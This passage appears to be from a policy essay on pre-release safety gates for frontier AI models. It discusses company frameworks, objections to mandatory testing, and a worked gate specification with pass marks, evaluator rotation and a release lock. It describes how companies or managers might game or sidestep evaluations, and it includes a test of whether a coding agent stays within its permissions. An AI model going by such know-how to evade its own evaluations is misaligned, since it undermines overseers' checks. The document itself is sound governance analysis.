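A developer can limit its exposure under this kind of law by promising less in the document the law covers. Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California separate from its own safety policy. OpenAI also has two documents, and says its voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Companies have good reasons to keep the documents separate, since they may want to try out a safeguard before making it a legal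 duty. But the most far-reaching promises may then be unenforceable.

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Their rules are therefore better at discouraging developers from skipping safety evaluations, and at punishing them later if they do, than at stopping a release.

The White House accord has no legal penalties. OpenAI presented its four outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thought this arrangement might well satisfy it, even though it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies, but the companies would be writing their own standards.

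### Objections to stronger gates

Critics expect companies to treat compulsory checks as paperwork. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports, but he doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company couldn't game. Under Gujarat's old audit system, the state received hundreds of reports and could trust few of them. In the experiment, auditors became much more honest when they knew that someone might repeat their work. This suggests that regulators would do better to require a few checks and retest some of them than to require a long report that nobody verifies.

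Early rules may also require the wrong checks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. He recommended that companies try rough safety practices and improve them quickly, much as they develop their products. A company can do this and still fix a pass mark in advance if it revises the rules only between models, never while testing one.

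Some people fear that large firms will write the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei's plan would let established laboratories exclude newcomers. He also complains that it does nothing to keep regulators honest. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which protects small firms, but the objection has some force once one of them is ready to compete with Anthropic. Paying evaluators from a common fund, with contributions that rise with revenue, would reduce the burden on a newcomer. Publishing the tests and the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to see, though it would not prevent it.

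Governments worry about rivals that don't follow the rules. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei estimates that leading US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If all progress stopped during a 90-day wait, the wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, but some progress would continue.

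Leads between US companies are shorter, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole advantage. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding some of theirs back. That risk is a reason for common rules for all US developers, as OpenAI argues in calling for shared standards. It is a weaker objection to testing itself, because a model that passes a ten-day check is delayed by only ten days.

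Delay can also harm the people a product would have helped. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will speed up similar discoveries. Suppose a new model would benefit its users by $1 million a week, and a two-week check has a 2% chance of preventing $200 million of harm. The delay costs users $2 million in lost benefits, but the check prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. If the chance were below 1%, it would not be worth running. A good gate should therefore drop checks that never change a decision and let developers release urgent safety fixes without waiting.

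### A gate for one release

Imagine a company that is about to release a model which writes and runs computer code. The main danger is that criminals will use it to break into other people's systems. Before training began, the company agreed to this specification:

| Part of the gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version for release, identified by a digital fingerprint. Further training, new tools or looser safeguards restart the affected tests |
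| Tests | Hacking ability with safeguards off, resistance to dangerous requests with safeguards on, and long tasks that show whether the model stays within its permissions |
| Pass mark for dangerous requests | No failures in 3,500 attempts, or one failure followed by none in another 1,700 |
| Minimum effort | 3,500 attempts and ten days for a full release, or 1,700 attempts without a failure and seven days for a release to 1,000 identified customers |
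| Evaluator | Chosen by lot from a qualified panel and paid from a common fund. A second evaluator repeats a fifth of the tests without warning |
| Default | The release system stays locked until the evaluator enters a pass on every test |
| Override | Only the board's safety committee can approve one, and it must first publish its reasons and the evaluator's reply |

The company set separate pass marks for the other two tests at the same time. The second chance after a single failure is meant to protect good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has about a 70% chance of completing 3,500 attempts without failing, and the second chance raises its overall chance of passing to 91%. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts still passes only about 5% of the time.

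Suppose a manager has promised to launch in 14 days. The model needs four more days of training, the evaluator can make 250 attempts a day, and the final decision takes two days. The earliest possible date for a full release is therefore day 20.

If the manager skipped the tests, the release system would stay locked. If the manager submitted today's checkpoint and kept training it, the final model's fingerprint would not match the submitted one. The manager also could not look for a more lenient evaluator. If the model fails and the manager asks for a retest of the unchanged model, the evaluator adds the new attempts to the old total.

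The manager can also save time legitimately. If the company pays for enough testers to make 350 attempts a day, the tests take ten days and a full release is possible on day 16. If the manager also gives up the last four days of training, it is possible on day 12. Or the manager could finish the training, keep the original testers and launch to 1,000 identified customers on day 13. To meet the deadline, the company then spends more money or gives up some quality or some early customers, but it doesn't shorten the check.

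The manager's best remaining option is to ask the safety committee for an override. Its members may agree, since the company gains from an early launch, but they would have to publish their reasons beside the evaluator's objections. That should deter an override they would be embarrassed to defend, though it may not deter one that looks reasonable and turns out to be wrong.

The pass mark could also be too lax. If criminals make 100,000 attempts a month, a failure rate of one in 1,000 gives them 100 successes, so the company would need to detect and ban people who keep trying. Senior managers can also withdraw a voluntary specification. A rule that changes apply only to later models would protect this release as long as the company followed it, but outsiders could enforce it only with a contract or a law.
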